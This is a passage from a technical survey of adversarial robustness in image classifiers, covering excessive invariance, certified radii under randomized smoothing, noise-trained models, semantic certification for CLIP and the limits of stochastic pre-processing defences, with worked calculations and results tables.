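The weak features illustrate the opposite failure. Each one is nearly useless, but with $\alpha = 0.1$ their sum has the right sign about 83% of the time. With 10,000 of them, shifting each by 0.02 is enough to reverse their combined evidence. Tramèr and colleagues argue that ordinary training produces a classifier with this vulnerability, and they add a few random label errors so that $x_1$ isn't a perfect predictor. But as defined, these errors are unrelated to the other features once $x_1$ is known, so the best classifier would still use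 $x_1$ alone. The argument would work if the errors were in $x_1$ itself. This gap doesn't affect the result about $x_2$.

### How far apart the training images are

A model can keep each training label everywhere within $\varepsilon$ only if no two differently labelled images are within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, because the image halfway between them would need both labels. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances under the $L_\infty$ norm in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. The two closest MNIST training images with different labels are 0.737 apart, so a sufficiently flexible model could fit the whole training set at a bound of 0.3. No model could do so at 0.4, because those two images are less than 0.8 apart.

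A researcher with an image editor altered the true label of 26% of test digits without changing any pixel's value by more than 0.3. So recognisable digits of other classes are much closer to the MNIST images than the dataset suggests. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that more data wouldn't help, because even an infinitely large version of MNIST might not include the altered digits.

Yang and colleagues use the same distances to argue that robustness and accuracy don't inherently trade off. Suppose the classes are at least $2r$ apart, and a classifier picks the class with the member closest to the input. An input moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class. The classifier therefore labels all the data correctly, and still does when inputs are moved by less than $r$. For the MNIST training set, $r$ is about 0.37.

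This theorem doesn't conflict with the experiments on altered digits, because it measures accuracy only at the data points and assumes that each label holds for everything within $r$. A classifier with this guarantee would keep a digit's original label after any redrawing within 0.3. Yang and colleagues took 0.1 as the typical attack size for MNIST, and at that size few edits would change the true label.

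The gap between classes is also a poor guide to how much perturbation to use in training. In *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), accuracy was expected to peak at a limit derived from this gap, but the best training perturbation was about twice that limit on two-dimensional data and less than a fifth of that limit on CIFAR-10.

### Shortcuts that survive an attack

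*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) studies when adversarial training makes a model rely on features like $x_2$. It analyses a linear model with "core" features, which determine the answer, and "spurious" features, which are only correlated with it. The damage from an $L_\infty$ attack is proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. To produce an output of $\pm1$, a linear model needs a weight of 2 on $x_1 = \pm0.5$ but only 1 on $x_2 = \pm1$, so the same attack does half as much damage to a model that uses $x_2$ instead of $x_1$.

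In the simulations, $L_\infty$ training increased reliance on spurious features only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. Training with $L_1$ or $L_2$ attacks increased this reliance even when the scales were equal. Under those norms the attacker must split a budget across the features, so a model that uses more features is harder to attack.

In photographs, the background can serve as a spurious feature. Moayeri and colleagues compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with ordinary ones on pictures of objects pasted onto new backgrounds. Replacing backgrounds typical of the object's class with random ones reduced accuracy, in relative terms, by 9.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50 and by 18.9% for one trained with an $L_2$ bound of 5. Nine of the ten $L_2$-trained networks and five of the ten $L_\infty$-trained ones lost more accuracy in absolute terms than ordinary networks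 did.

They also gave CIFAR-10 images a slight red or green tint that was correlated with the class. The stronger the correlation, the more accurate the resulting networks were under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints. A shortcut in the dataset can therefore raise a robustness score. Neither experiment produced invariance examples, since the objects didn't change, but a network that relies heavily on the background could plausibly miss a change of object.

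### Adding Gaussian noise to the same problem

Tramèr and colleagues analyze only worst-case changes. The calculation below, which isn't in their paper, applies Gaussian noise to a simplified version of their problem, with no weak features or label errors and with $x_2$ matching the label at odds of 21 to 1. It assumes, as Pal and Sulam do, that noise-augmented training finds the best possible classifier for the noisy data.

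With noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the noisy value of $x_1$ is centred on $0.5$ for positive inputs and $-0.5$ for negative ones. The log of the ratio between these two Gaussian densities is

$$\frac{(x_1+0.5)^2-(x_1-0.5)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{x_1}{\sigma^2}.$$

Adding the evidence from $x_2$ gives the log-odds that the label is positive:

$$\frac{x_1}{\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{21\,e^{2x_2/\sigma^2}+1}{e^{2x_2/\sigma^2}+21}.$$

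The classifier answers "positive" when this is above zero. As noise increases, the evidence from $x_1$ shrinks toward zero. The second term is at most $\ln 21 \approx 3.04$, because even a perfect reading of $x_2$ gives odds of only 21 to 1. At $x_2 = 1$, this term stays close to its maximum for both noise levels below.

Now take an input with $x_1 = -0.5$ and $x_2 = 1$, whose true label is negative.

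| Noise $\sigma$ | Noisy copies with a false label | Evidence from $x_1$ | Evidence from $x_2$ | Total | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3% | −8 | +3.04 | −4.96 | negative (right) |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | −2 | +3.04 | +1.04 | positive (wrong) |

The prediction switches at $\sigma = \sqrt{0.5/3.04} \approx 0.41$, when about 11% of the noisy copies have a false label. Most labels are still correct then, but $x_2$ has become the better predictor of the copied label. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the sign of the noisy $x_1$ disagrees with the copied label 15.9% of the time, compared with about 6.6% for the sign of the noisy $x_2$.

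A clean test set would barely reveal the difference. The model trained at $\sigma = 0.25$ gets every clean input right, and the one trained at $\sigma = 0.5$ gets 95.5% right, since it is wrong only when $x_1$ and $x_2$ disagree. More thorough cleaning makes the problem harder to notice and makes it start at a lower noise level. If $x_2$ matched the label 99.9% of the time, ignoring $x_1$ would lower accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, and the model would start ignoring it at $\sigma \approx 0.27$.

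Invariance examples also exist below the switching point. When $x_2 = 1$, the model's boundary is at $x_1 = -3.04\,\sigma^2$ instead of zero. At $\sigma = 0.25$ this is $-0.19$, so moving $x_1$ from $0.5$ to $-0.1$ changes the true label but not the prediction. The switching point is $\sigma = 0.41$, where the model's boundary reaches $x_1 = -0.5$, a value that occurs in the data.

All of this happens because each noisy copy keeps the label of its original input. If the oracle relabelled each noisy copy, the best classifier would follow the sign of $x_1$ at every noise level.

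This small problem makes random noise look more dangerous than it would be for most images, because the true label depends on a single number. Suppose instead that $n$ pixels are either all $0.5$ or all $-0.5$, and the oracle uses their sum. Their evidence is $n$ times as strong, so the switch can't happen until $\sigma$ reaches at least $0.41\sqrt{n}$. For 26 pixels, about the number changed in successful few-pixel edits to MNIST digits, that is a noise level of about 2, or twice the full range of a pixel. An $L_\infty$ attacker can still move all 26 pixels across zero with a bound of just over 0.5, the same bound as for one pixel.

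### Why no single bound removes both failures

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance measure aligned with the oracle if every input is closer to all members of its own class than to any member of another class. In symbols, whenever $\mathcal{O}(a) = \mathcal{O}(x)$ and $\mathcal{O}(b) \neq \mathcal{O}(x)$,

$$\mathrm{dist}(x,a) < \mathrm{dist}(x,b).$$

The $L_\infty$ norm fails this condition in their two-class problem, even though the classes are fully separated. The input $(0.5, 1)$ is 2 away from $(0.5, -1)$, which has the same label, but only 1 away from $(-0.5, 1)$, which has the other label. Separation therefore doesn't guarantee alignment. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) makes a similar distinction and describes samples that are far from other classes but even further from their own.

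The trade-off follows in a few steps. Let $x$ be an input where the measure is misaligned, and let $b$ be the closest input with another recognisable label, at distance $\varepsilon^*(x)$. Because of the misalignment, there is an input $a$ with the same label as $x$ that is further away than $b$. A developer then has to choose a training bound $\varepsilon$:

1. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, training places no requirement on the prediction at $a$. The model may get $a$ wrong even though the true label hasn't changed.
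2. If $\varepsilon$ is at least $\varepsilon^*(x)$, successful training makes $b$ an invariance example.

With a small bound, an error at $a$ is possible but not certain. The argument is about what the training objective can guarantee, and it doesn't show that every classifier must fail. In the two-class problem, for example, a classifier that follows the sign of $x_1$ avoids both kinds of failure.

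*On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues for varying the bound from place to place, because classes are better separated in some regions than in others. This would help with digits, since some are much easier to redraw than others. But it would not help in the two-class problem, where the true boundary is 0.5 away from every input and the conflict arises because a change of 0.9 matters in one direction and not in the other.

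The conflict disappears if the allowed changes stop at the true boundary. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, prove this for networks that classify a node in a graph, such as a paper in a citation network, from its features and links. They used random graphs with known probabilities, so they could compute the most likely class after any change to the links and use it as the oracle. They penalised a classifier for changing its prediction when the class stays the same and for keeping it when the class changes. The most accurate possible classifier also minimises both penalties, so training for robustness in this sense requires no loss of accuracy.

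The usual attack bounds for graphs allow changes that cross the true class boundary. When node features were only weakly informative, changing as many links as a node already had changed the true class of 60% of nodes. Gosch and colleagues found that 30.3% of one standard network's measured robustness came from predictions that stayed the same after the true class had changed. Under a stronger attack, the figure was 11.4%. This is another case of excessive invariance in ordinary networks with no defence.

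### What a perfectly aligned measure would require

Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding an aligned distance measure is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, and that a solution to either problem would give a solution to the other.

Someone with an aligned distance measure for digits needs only ten labelled examples, one for each digit, to classify every new image correctly. They give the image the same label as the closest example. If the image is a 3, alignment guarantees that the example of a 3 is closer than the other nine.

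Suppose someone has a perfect classifier. They can define the distance between two images as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it doesn't. This distance is aligned, but it is useless for deciding whether a change is small, because all 3s are at distance 0 from each other.

The lemma covers only perfect alignment. Suppose instead that, for any two classes, a random digit is closer to a random member of its own class than to a random member of the other class 99% of the time. If we label a digit by picking the closest of ten random examples, one from each class, the label is wrong at most $9 \times 1\% = 9\%$ of the time. Building a distance measure this good is therefore at least as hard as building a digit classifier with 91% accuracy, though such a classifier is easy to build. But being right on average offers little protection, because an attacker will look for the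 exceptions, and a measure derived from a neural network may have its own adversarial examples.

A defence can also work without a perfectly aligned distance measure. In the two-class problem, a measure that counts only the change in $x_1$ isn't aligned over all possible inputs, because $x_1 = 0.1$ is closer to $-0.1$ than to $5$. But training with a bound of 0.49 under this measure allows any change to $x_2$, so a model that succeeds has to ignore $x_2$ and use $x_1$. The lemma therefore doesn't rule out useful approximate measures, including learned ones. The difficulty is knowing which changes matter, though people already know this for some changes.

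### Varying what is known not to matter

Tramèr and colleagues suggest using that knowledge in data augmentation. A developer who knows that $x_2$ is irrelevant can randomise it in the training data so that it no longer predicts the label.

In the noise calculation, this removes the second term, and the model's boundary returns to $x_1 = 0$ at every noise level. Randomising $x_2$ in only half of the training copies also helps. It lowers the odds from 21:1 to about 2.7:1 and moves the switch from $\sigma \approx 0.41$ to about 0.73.

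Augmentation exposes the problem with a large worst-case bound but doesn't make the bound safe. With $x_2$ randomised and a bound of 0.99, the attacker can move $x_1$ to zero from either class, so no model can exceed 50% robust accuracy. A developer would see training fail instead of getting a model with a high score and a hidden flaw.

Tramèr and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST with rotations and shifts. For every training image, they sampled ten random combinations of rotation and shift, ran a 40-step $L_\infty$ attack on each result, and trained on the most damaging one. They used bounds from 0 to 0.4. As in the two-class problem, robustness became harder to achieve as the bound grew. For bounds of 0.25 and above, training converged only if they started with a bound of 0.2 and raised it gradually.

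On the altered digits with a bound of 0.4, the rotations and shifts improved the networks' agreement with people, but networks trained with large bounds still agreed with people less than an undefended network did. The test may also overstate the benefit, because the researchers had used rotations and shifts to make the altered digits. They didn't try the method on networks trained with random noise.

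The benefit is limited, possibly because rotations and shifts leave some overly robust features intact. For example, the number of bright pixels in a digit hardly changes when the digit moves or turns, so a network can still use it to recognise an 8. Varying the stroke thickness would weaken that clue, but a developer would have to know about it first.

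## Randomized smoothing, which adds noise in training and at query time

The digit network was certified by tracking intervals through every layer. In 2019, no method of that kind worked on networks large enough for ImageNet. Randomized smoothing works with a network of any size or design because it gets its guarantee from counting the network's predictions on noisy copies of the input. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the form of the guarantee used below. The method adds noise both in training and at prediction, so if a smoothed classifier ignores changes that matter, either use of noise could be the cause.

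### From noisy votes to a certified radius

Call the trained network the base classifier, $f$, and let $\eta$ be Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every pixel value. The smoothed classifier $g$ returns the class that $f$ outputs most often under this noise:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big).$$

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them:

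1. Train $f$ on images with Gaussian noise of level $\sigma$.
2. Given a new image, classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, class $A$.
3. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies. From the share that get answer $A$, calculate $p_A$, a lower limit on the probability of $A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If $p_A$ is above one half, return $A$ and a certified radius. Otherwise abstain.

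Training with noise is meant to make the votes accurate. With $\sigma = 0.5$, the noise on a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has an $L_2$ length of about 194. A network trained only on clean photographs has not been trained on inputs like these, so its votes would be inaccurate and the proof would certify them anyway.

If $p_B$ is an upper limit on the probability of every other class, the prediction cannot change within the $L_2$ radius

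$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) \approx 2.33$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) \approx -2.33$, so $R \approx 0.25 \times 4.65 \approx 1.16$.

The proof considers an attacker who moves the image by $\delta$, which moves the whole cloud of noisy copies with it. Cohen and colleagues ask which base classifier would lose the most votes for $A$, given that it started with a share of $p_A$. The answer is one with a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, and its share of votes falls to

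$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right).$$

In the example, a move of length 1 leaves at least 63% of the votes with $A$, and a move of length 1.16 could leave only half. Ford and colleagues' corresponding formula gives a proven lower limit for the majority vote, but only an estimate for a network that classifies an image once.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these vote shares alone. The number of votes also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, $p_A$ is only about 0.99993, which caps the radius at about $3.8\sigma$. Their ImageNet results, from a sample of 500 test images, were as follows.

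| Certified radius | Correct and certified | Correct, no attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

The two accuracies in each row come from the noise level that worked best for that radius. The paper lists 0.5 as the best level for a radius of 2.0, but 100,000 votes at $\sigma = 0.5$ can't certify a radius beyond about 1.9. That row's results probably come from a higher noise level, in which case its figure for unattacked images is also wrong.

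### What the radius guarantees

As with the certified digit network, the guarantee covers only the prediction, and the formula doesn't use the true label. With $\sigma = 1$, even a classifier that always outputs "7" gets a certified radius of 3.8 on every image.

If $g$ classifies $x$ correctly and the certified radius $R$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the distance to the nearest change in the true label, then the certified ball contains an invariance example. If $R$ is smaller, the ball contains none. But $R$ is only a lower bound, and the prediction may stay the same much further out, so there may still be invariance examples outside the ball.

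Smoothing doesn't make this failure inevitable. Suppose someone edits a 3 into a 5 with a change of length $D$, and the smoothed classifier classifies both correctly. Their certified regions can't overlap, so the two radii add up to at most $D$. If the base classifier has a flat boundary halfway between them, each radius is exactly $D/2$, whatever the noise level. If the certified radius around the 3 is large enough to include the 5, the smoothed classifier misclassifies the 5, and either the voting or the training could be the cause.

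### How voting alone can erase a class

A smoothed classifier can make mistakes even when its base classifier $f$ makes none. Suppose the input is a single number whose true label is "inside" between −1 and 1 and "outside" everywhere else, and $f$ labels every input correctly. With $\sigma = 1.5$, only 49.5% of the noisy copies of 0 land inside. The share is smaller for every other input, so the smoothed classifier answers "outside" everywhere.

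The input 1.2 is outside, and about 62% of its noisy copies also land outside, which gives a certified radius of 0.47, although the true label changes at a distance of only 0.2. The certificate is valid, but it covers inputs from 0.73 to 1, for which "outside" is wrong.

Mohapatra and colleagues show that a class disappears at much lower noise levels when inputs have many dimensions. Gaussian noise in $d$ dimensions moves a point by about $\sigma\sqrt d$. If a class occupies a ball of radius $r$, then once $\sigma\sqrt d$ exceeds $r$, most noisy copies of even its center fall outside the ball. With two classes, one of which is a ball of radius 1, that class disappears at $\sigma = 0.651$ in 3 dimensions and at $\sigma = 0.141$ in 50.

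Images with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1 all fit in a ball of radius $\sqrt d/2$. Mohapatra and colleagues calculate that if a class's region also fits in that ball, it loses all its certificates by $\sigma = 0.708$, however many pixels the images have. A real network's regions may extend far beyond the range of actual images, so they also study unbounded regions. These shrink under enough noise if they fit inside a sufficiently narrow cone. The condition is not very strict, since for CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, the cone's sides can be up to 83.2 degrees from its axis.

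To separate the two uses of noise, they first applied voting to networks trained on clean images. With $\sigma = 0.25$, at least three quarters of the CIFAR-10 classes had an accuracy of zero. On ImageNet, the median class's accuracy fell from 78% to 10%, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ it reached zero. They then added the same level of noise in training. The table gives the accuracy of the worst and best CIFAR-10 classes after voting.

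| Noise $\sigma$ | Clean training | Noise training | Noise training, 10 copies per image | Noise training, 50 copies per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0–100% | 67–94% | 76–96% | 68–97% |
| 0.25 | 0–72% | 55–90% | 68–92% | 48–84% |
| 0.50 | 0–98% | 46–84% | 51–84% | 0–87% |
| 1.00 | not reported | 22–73% | 28–74% | 3–64% |

Noise training helped a great deal but left a wide gap, which grew with the noise. At $\sigma = 1$, the smoothed network recognised 22% of cats and 68% of ships. Using ten noisy copies of each image at every training step, to better estimate the average loss, narrowed the gap a little, but using fifty widened it.

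Mohapatra and colleagues give two reasons why training with noise doesn't repair the damage. First, it tends to enlarge compact classes, which offsets the shrinkage, but the two effects differ in size, and at high noise some classes dominate the others. Second, training penalises every noisy copy that the network gets wrong, while the smoothed prediction depends only on which class gets the most votes. If the network classifies 55% of an image's noisy copies correctly, the smoothed prediction is already correct, but training continues to reduce the loss on the other 45%, possibly at the expense of an image that is about to lose its majority.

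These misclassified test images suggest which edits to try, though they aren't evidence of invariance examples. If voting has shrunk the region classified as cat, the smoothed classifier is likely to miss a small edit that turns something else into a cat.

### When noise in training helps the vote

Pal and Sulam find that, with two classes, whether training noise helps depends on the interference distance, which is the distance between separate regions of the same class. Training noise can help when those regions are close together, but it only adds to the damage when they are far apart.

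In a numerical example of their one-dimensional argument, inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The true label is negative in a narrow gap from −0.1 to 0.1, positive in the rest of that range, and negative everywhere outside it. The voting noise is uniform and moves an input by up to 1.85 in either direction, a range of 3.7.

The two positive stretches have a total length of 1.8, so with a perfect base classifier, no input gets more than $1.8/3.7 \approx 49\%$ positive votes. The smoothed classifier therefore labels every input negative and is wrong on 90% of them.

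Suppose training now adds uniform noise of up to 0.5 in either direction. Around the middle of the gap, 80% of that range is positive, so the noise-trained classifier labels inputs there positive too. This joins the two stretches into one of length 2, which can win $2/3.7 \approx 54\%$ of the vote. The smoothed classifier is then right on every input except those in the gap, and its error drops from 90% to 10%.

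If the gap were wider than 0.5, training noise of this size could no longer fill it and would bring no benefit.

The improvement comes from training the network to ignore the gap. Moving an input from 0.15 to 0.05 changes its true label, but the noise-trained classifier outputs "positive" both times, even before any voting. The alternative, a classifier that always outputs "negative", also has invariance examples because it misses the reverse change, from 0.05 to 0.15. Training noise can improve accuracy on clean inputs because it removes a real distinction that few inputs depend on.

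For any number of dimensions, Pal and Sulam construct problems with well-separated, ball-shaped regions where every amount of training noise within the separation distance increases the error, and others with close regions where some amount reduces it. They also prove an upper limit, again for any number of dimensions, on the extra error for any arrangement of bounded regions. This limit rises with both the training noise and the voting noise, so it gives no reason to expect a benefit from training noise without further assumptions about the data.

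The theory calculates the best possible noise-trained classifier by averaging the true label over the noise around each point, which is exact only if inputs are evenly spread. Photographs are not evenly spread, so the theory needs to be checked by experiment. On artificial data made of discs of radius 10, training noise never helped when the discs were at least 3 apart, but it helped at smaller separations when the voting noise was strong enough. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always helped. Pal and Sulam take this as a sign that real classes have regions packed closely together, though they don't measure the distances between them.

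The best training noise often differed from the voting noise. The certificate depends only on the noise used in voting, so a developer can change the training noise without invalidating the proof. These measurements all used clean test images, and the setting with the lowest error on them may not best preserve real distinctions.

### Labels that a noise-trained model can't fit

*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (Gao, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) represents a noise-trained model as a weighted vote among the training images. Each image votes for its own label, and its weight at any point is the density of the noise at the distance between the image and that point.

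When the noise is below a threshold level, the model can provably fit any labels assigned to the training images, because each image outweighs all the others at its own location. Above that level, some labellings become impossible to fit. The simplest is one where a single image has a different label from all the rest and its neighbours together outweigh it.

Their example has nine points in a plane. One, at $(1, 0.5)$, is negative and the other eight are positive. The noise is uniform over a disc around each point. With a disc of radius 1/8, no point's noise reaches another point, and the model fits all nine labels. With a radius of 2, noise from three positive points reaches the negative one, so the model labels it positive by three votes to one. The theorem applies equally to correct and incorrect labels. The change is an improvement if the negative label was a mistake, but it loses a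 real distinction if the point is a genuine exception.

To see whether real networks behave this way, Gao and colleagues gave MNIST images random labels and trained on them 30 times at each of several noise levels. Without noise, the network memorised every label. As the noise increased, it fitted fewer labels, while its test accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. All training runs lasted 200 passes through the data, and the loss was higher with noise, so slower learning could explain part of the drop in memorisation. Random labels are also an extreme case, because nearby images have different labels far more often than in real data.

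Gao and colleagues also compared noise-trained networks with and without voting. At low noise levels, the two resisted attacks about equally well, though each faced a different attack. Much of the practical resistance to sensitivity examples therefore seems to come from training, although the proof comes entirely from the vote.

### Certified radii and label-changing edits

Whether a certified radius is large enough to include a label-changing edit depends on the dataset. The table compares radii from smoothed classifiers with the $L_2$ lengths of edits described earlier. The lengths for MNIST and CIFAR-10 were converted from other norms.

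| Dataset | Certified radii | Label-changing edits |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | at most 1.9 with $\sigma = 0.5$, 3.8 with $\sigma = 1$ | roughly 2.5 to 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | average 0.80 with $\sigma = 0.5$, 1.07 with $\sigma = 1$ | at most 1.74 |
| ImageNet | 3.0 for 12% of images | 19 and 22 |

On ImageNet, the known edits are far larger than the radii that smoothed classifiers certify. A smoothed classifier would need a unanimous vote with $\sigma = 5$, or noise five times a pixel's full range, to certify a radius that included the change from goldfinch to pineapple. A radius of 3.0 does allow every colour value in a 10-by-10-pixel patch to change by 0.17, which could tint a small object but would seldom replace it.

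Higher resolution doesn't obviously change this comparison. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, so developers can certify larger radii on them. But the same visible edit also has a larger $L_2$ length at higher resolution. If a photograph has four times as many pixels along each side, a replaced object covers 16 times as many pixels, which makes the $L_2$ length of the edit four times as large.

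The overlap is most plausible on MNIST. The successful few-pixel edits changed about 26 pixels, each by at least half of its range, which gives the lengths in the table. With $\sigma = 0.5$, no certificate from 100,000 votes can have a radius that large. With $\sigma = 1$, a radius of 2.5 requires $p_A$ to be about 99.4%. If a smoothed classifier reached that $p_A$ on a digit with a successful edit within that radius, its certificate would guarantee that the edit is an invariance example.

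Gao and colleagues attacked MNIST classifiers with $L_2$ bounds of up to 5.0 and counted any prediction that differed from the original label as an error. At a bound of 5.0, some of the allowed changes could turn one digit into another. However, they also normalised the images by dividing pixel values by 0.31. If they measured the bound after that step, it corresponds to only about 1.5 on the usual scale, which is smaller than most of the known edits that turn one digit into another.

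CIFAR-10 is harder to judge. In Bartoldson and colleagues' study, attacks with an $L_2$ length of at most 1.74 changed the apparent class of roughly 280 test images. In the experiments by Mohapatra and colleagues, the average certified radius of correctly classified images exceeded 1.74 only at $\sigma = 3$, where it was 1.80 and the best class had an accuracy of 41%. Individual images can have much larger radii than the average, but an image that a small change can move into another class is probably borderline, and borderline images tend to get divided votes and small radii. Checking the radii of those 280 images would settle the question for this set.

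None of these comparisons covers changes beyond the certified radius. A smoothed ImageNet classifier with a radius of 1 might respond to the pineapple or ignore it, and the certificate is compatible with both. The experiments in these four papers can't distinguish these cases, because they score every prediction against the original image's label. Tramèr and colleagues' tests on altered digits included a certified network, but not a smoothed one. A direct test would run their relabelled digits through four versions of the same classifier, with noise in training only, in voting only, in both and in neither.

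### Certificates for changes described in words

A certified $L_2$ radius treats all directions of change equally, but the true label is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Some recent certificates therefore cover a specified kind of change instead. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) does this for CLIP, used as a classifier that picks the class whose caption embedding is closest to the image's embedding. The method uses no noise or voting.

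The user describes the change with a pair of captions, such as "a photo of gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". The embeddings of these captions define a plane. The method takes the part of the picture's embedding that lies in this plane, rotates it from its starting angle towards the second caption, and leaves the rest of the embedding alone. At angle $\varphi$, the lead of one class over another is

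$$m(\varphi) = A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C,$$

where $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the picture and the captions. Setting $m(\varphi)$ to zero gives the exact angles at which the prediction can change, so the certificate is a complete list of intervals with the predicted class for each.

For one picture of gyoza, the prediction changed to samosa 77% of the way towards "triangular" and to dumplings 63% of the way towards "soft". It never changed on the way towards "on a plate".

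Putting gyoza on a plate doesn't turn it into another food, so a stable prediction is correct. The triangular case is harder because the right answer depends on what the change is supposed to be. If the picture still shows gyoza, only folded differently, then switching to samosa is a mistake and the certificate has located a sensitivity failure. If the altered embedding corresponds to something people would call a samosa, then the switch is right, and a network that kept answering "gyoza" throughout would be excessively invariant. The caption, "triangular gyoza", favours the first reading, but Yang and colleagues describe the new classes in their examples as plausible, which fits the second.

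The calculation can't distinguish between them, because it finds where the prediction changes, not where it should change. It also changes an embedding rather than an image, so there may be no photograph for a person to label.

Yang and colleagues checked their method against sequences of images that gradually acquire the named property. They compared the share of each sequence that kept its original prediction with the share certified to keep it. On generated images, the two differed by at most 9.6 percentage points on average when captions defined the change. An older method that blends two images in a straight line was off by 8.4 to 19.3 points. On real photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, the caption-based certificates were off by 26.8 points. CLIP put the real photographs in order, so that comparison isn't fully independent of the model under test.

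They also allow for a mismatch between captions and pictures. If a class leads by a large enough margin, its prediction holds for every embedding within a chosen distance of the calculated path. The user has to choose that distance, and Yang and colleagues tried a range of values without measuring the real mismatch. A developer who certifies "on a plate" can reasonably judge that plates don't matter to the label, but one who certifies "triangular" needs somebody to decide how far the shape can change before the food is no longer gyoza.

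## Random transformations at query time, and why training on them undoes the defence

Randomized smoothing uses query-time noise to prove that a prediction won't change, but many other defences use it only to interfere with the attacker's search. To find a sensitivity example, an attacker usually tries many small changes to an image and keeps those that bring the network closer to a mistake. If the program randomly rotates, crops or blurs the image before each prediction, the same image gets different scores, and the attacker can't easily tell whether a change helped.

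These transformations also cause ordinary mistakes, so developers often train the network on transformed images. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, argue that this training removes the protection. Let $\theta$ be the random settings of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, and $t_\theta(x)$ the transformed image. A network $F$ is invariant to the transformation if

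$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x)\quad\text{for every }\theta\text{ and every }x.$$

An invariant network gives the same answers with and without the transformation, so the transformation doesn't stop any image that would otherwise fool it. The blog post *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?* describes training on transformed images as teaching the model to ignore the defence.

### Four stages of a two-class problem

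Gao and colleagues illustrate this with inputs that are single numbers. The classes, $-1$ and $+1$, are equally common, and the inputs in class $y$ are Gaussian with mean $y$ and standard deviation 1. An attacker can move an input by up to $\varepsilon$. They define robust accuracy as the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{P(\text{correct before and after the attack})}{P(\text{correct before the attack})}.$$

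With $\varepsilon = 1$, the four stages work out as follows.

1. **No defence.** The classifier answers with the sign of $x$, which is correct for $\Phi(1) = 84.1\%$ of inputs. An input survives the attack if it is more than 1 from zero on the correct side, which is true of 50%. Robust accuracy is $50/84.1 = 59.4\%$.
2. **Noise added.** The program adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 before classifying. Noisy inputs have variance 2 and are centred on 0 for the negative class and 2 for the positive class. The classifier still uses the sign, so it is right on 50% of negative inputs and $\Phi(2/\sqrt2) = 92.1\%$ of positive ones. Under attack these fall to 24.0% and 76.0%.
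3. **Training on the noise.** The best threshold for noisy inputs is 1, halfway between the two centres. The classifier is now right on $\Phi(1/\sqrt2) = 76.0\%$ of both classes, and on 50% under attack.
4. **Majority vote.** The program classifies many noisy copies of each input. If $x$ is positive, more than half of the copies land above 1, and if $x$ is negative, fewer than half do. The majority answer is therefore the sign of $x$, as in the first stage.

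| Stage | Correct before attack | Correct before and after | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |
| Noise added | 71.1% | 50% | 70.4% |
| Trained on the noise | 76.0% | 50% | 65.8% |
| Majority vote | 84.1% | 50% | 59.4% |

(The appendix to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* once gives 67.7% for the second stage, but its own formula gives 70.4%.)

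At $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise raises robust accuracy without increasing the share of inputs classified correctly both before and after the attack. It makes the classifier wrong on more inputs before the attack, and robust accuracy excludes those inputs. The third column, which gives this share, is constant only because $\varepsilon = 1$. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the noise lowers the share from 69.1% to 60.9%, yet robust accuracy rises from 82.2% to 85.7%. At $\varepsilon = 2$, the noise does help, raising the share from 15.9% to 28.9%.

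Gao and colleagues prove that, in this problem, moving the threshold from 0 towards 1 increases accuracy and invariance to the noise but reduces robust accuracy. They measure invariance here as the share of inputs on which the defended and undefended classifiers agree.

The effect of training depends on the noise having a mean of 1. If the mean were 0, the sign would already be the best rule for noisy inputs, and training would change nothing. Real networks make mistakes on transformed images partly because those images look unlike the training images, and the shift in the mean represents this difference.

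### Fine-tuning on transformed images

Gao and colleagues tested the argument on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They took a ResNet-34 that was 96.9% accurate on ordinary images and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on images transformed by the defence.

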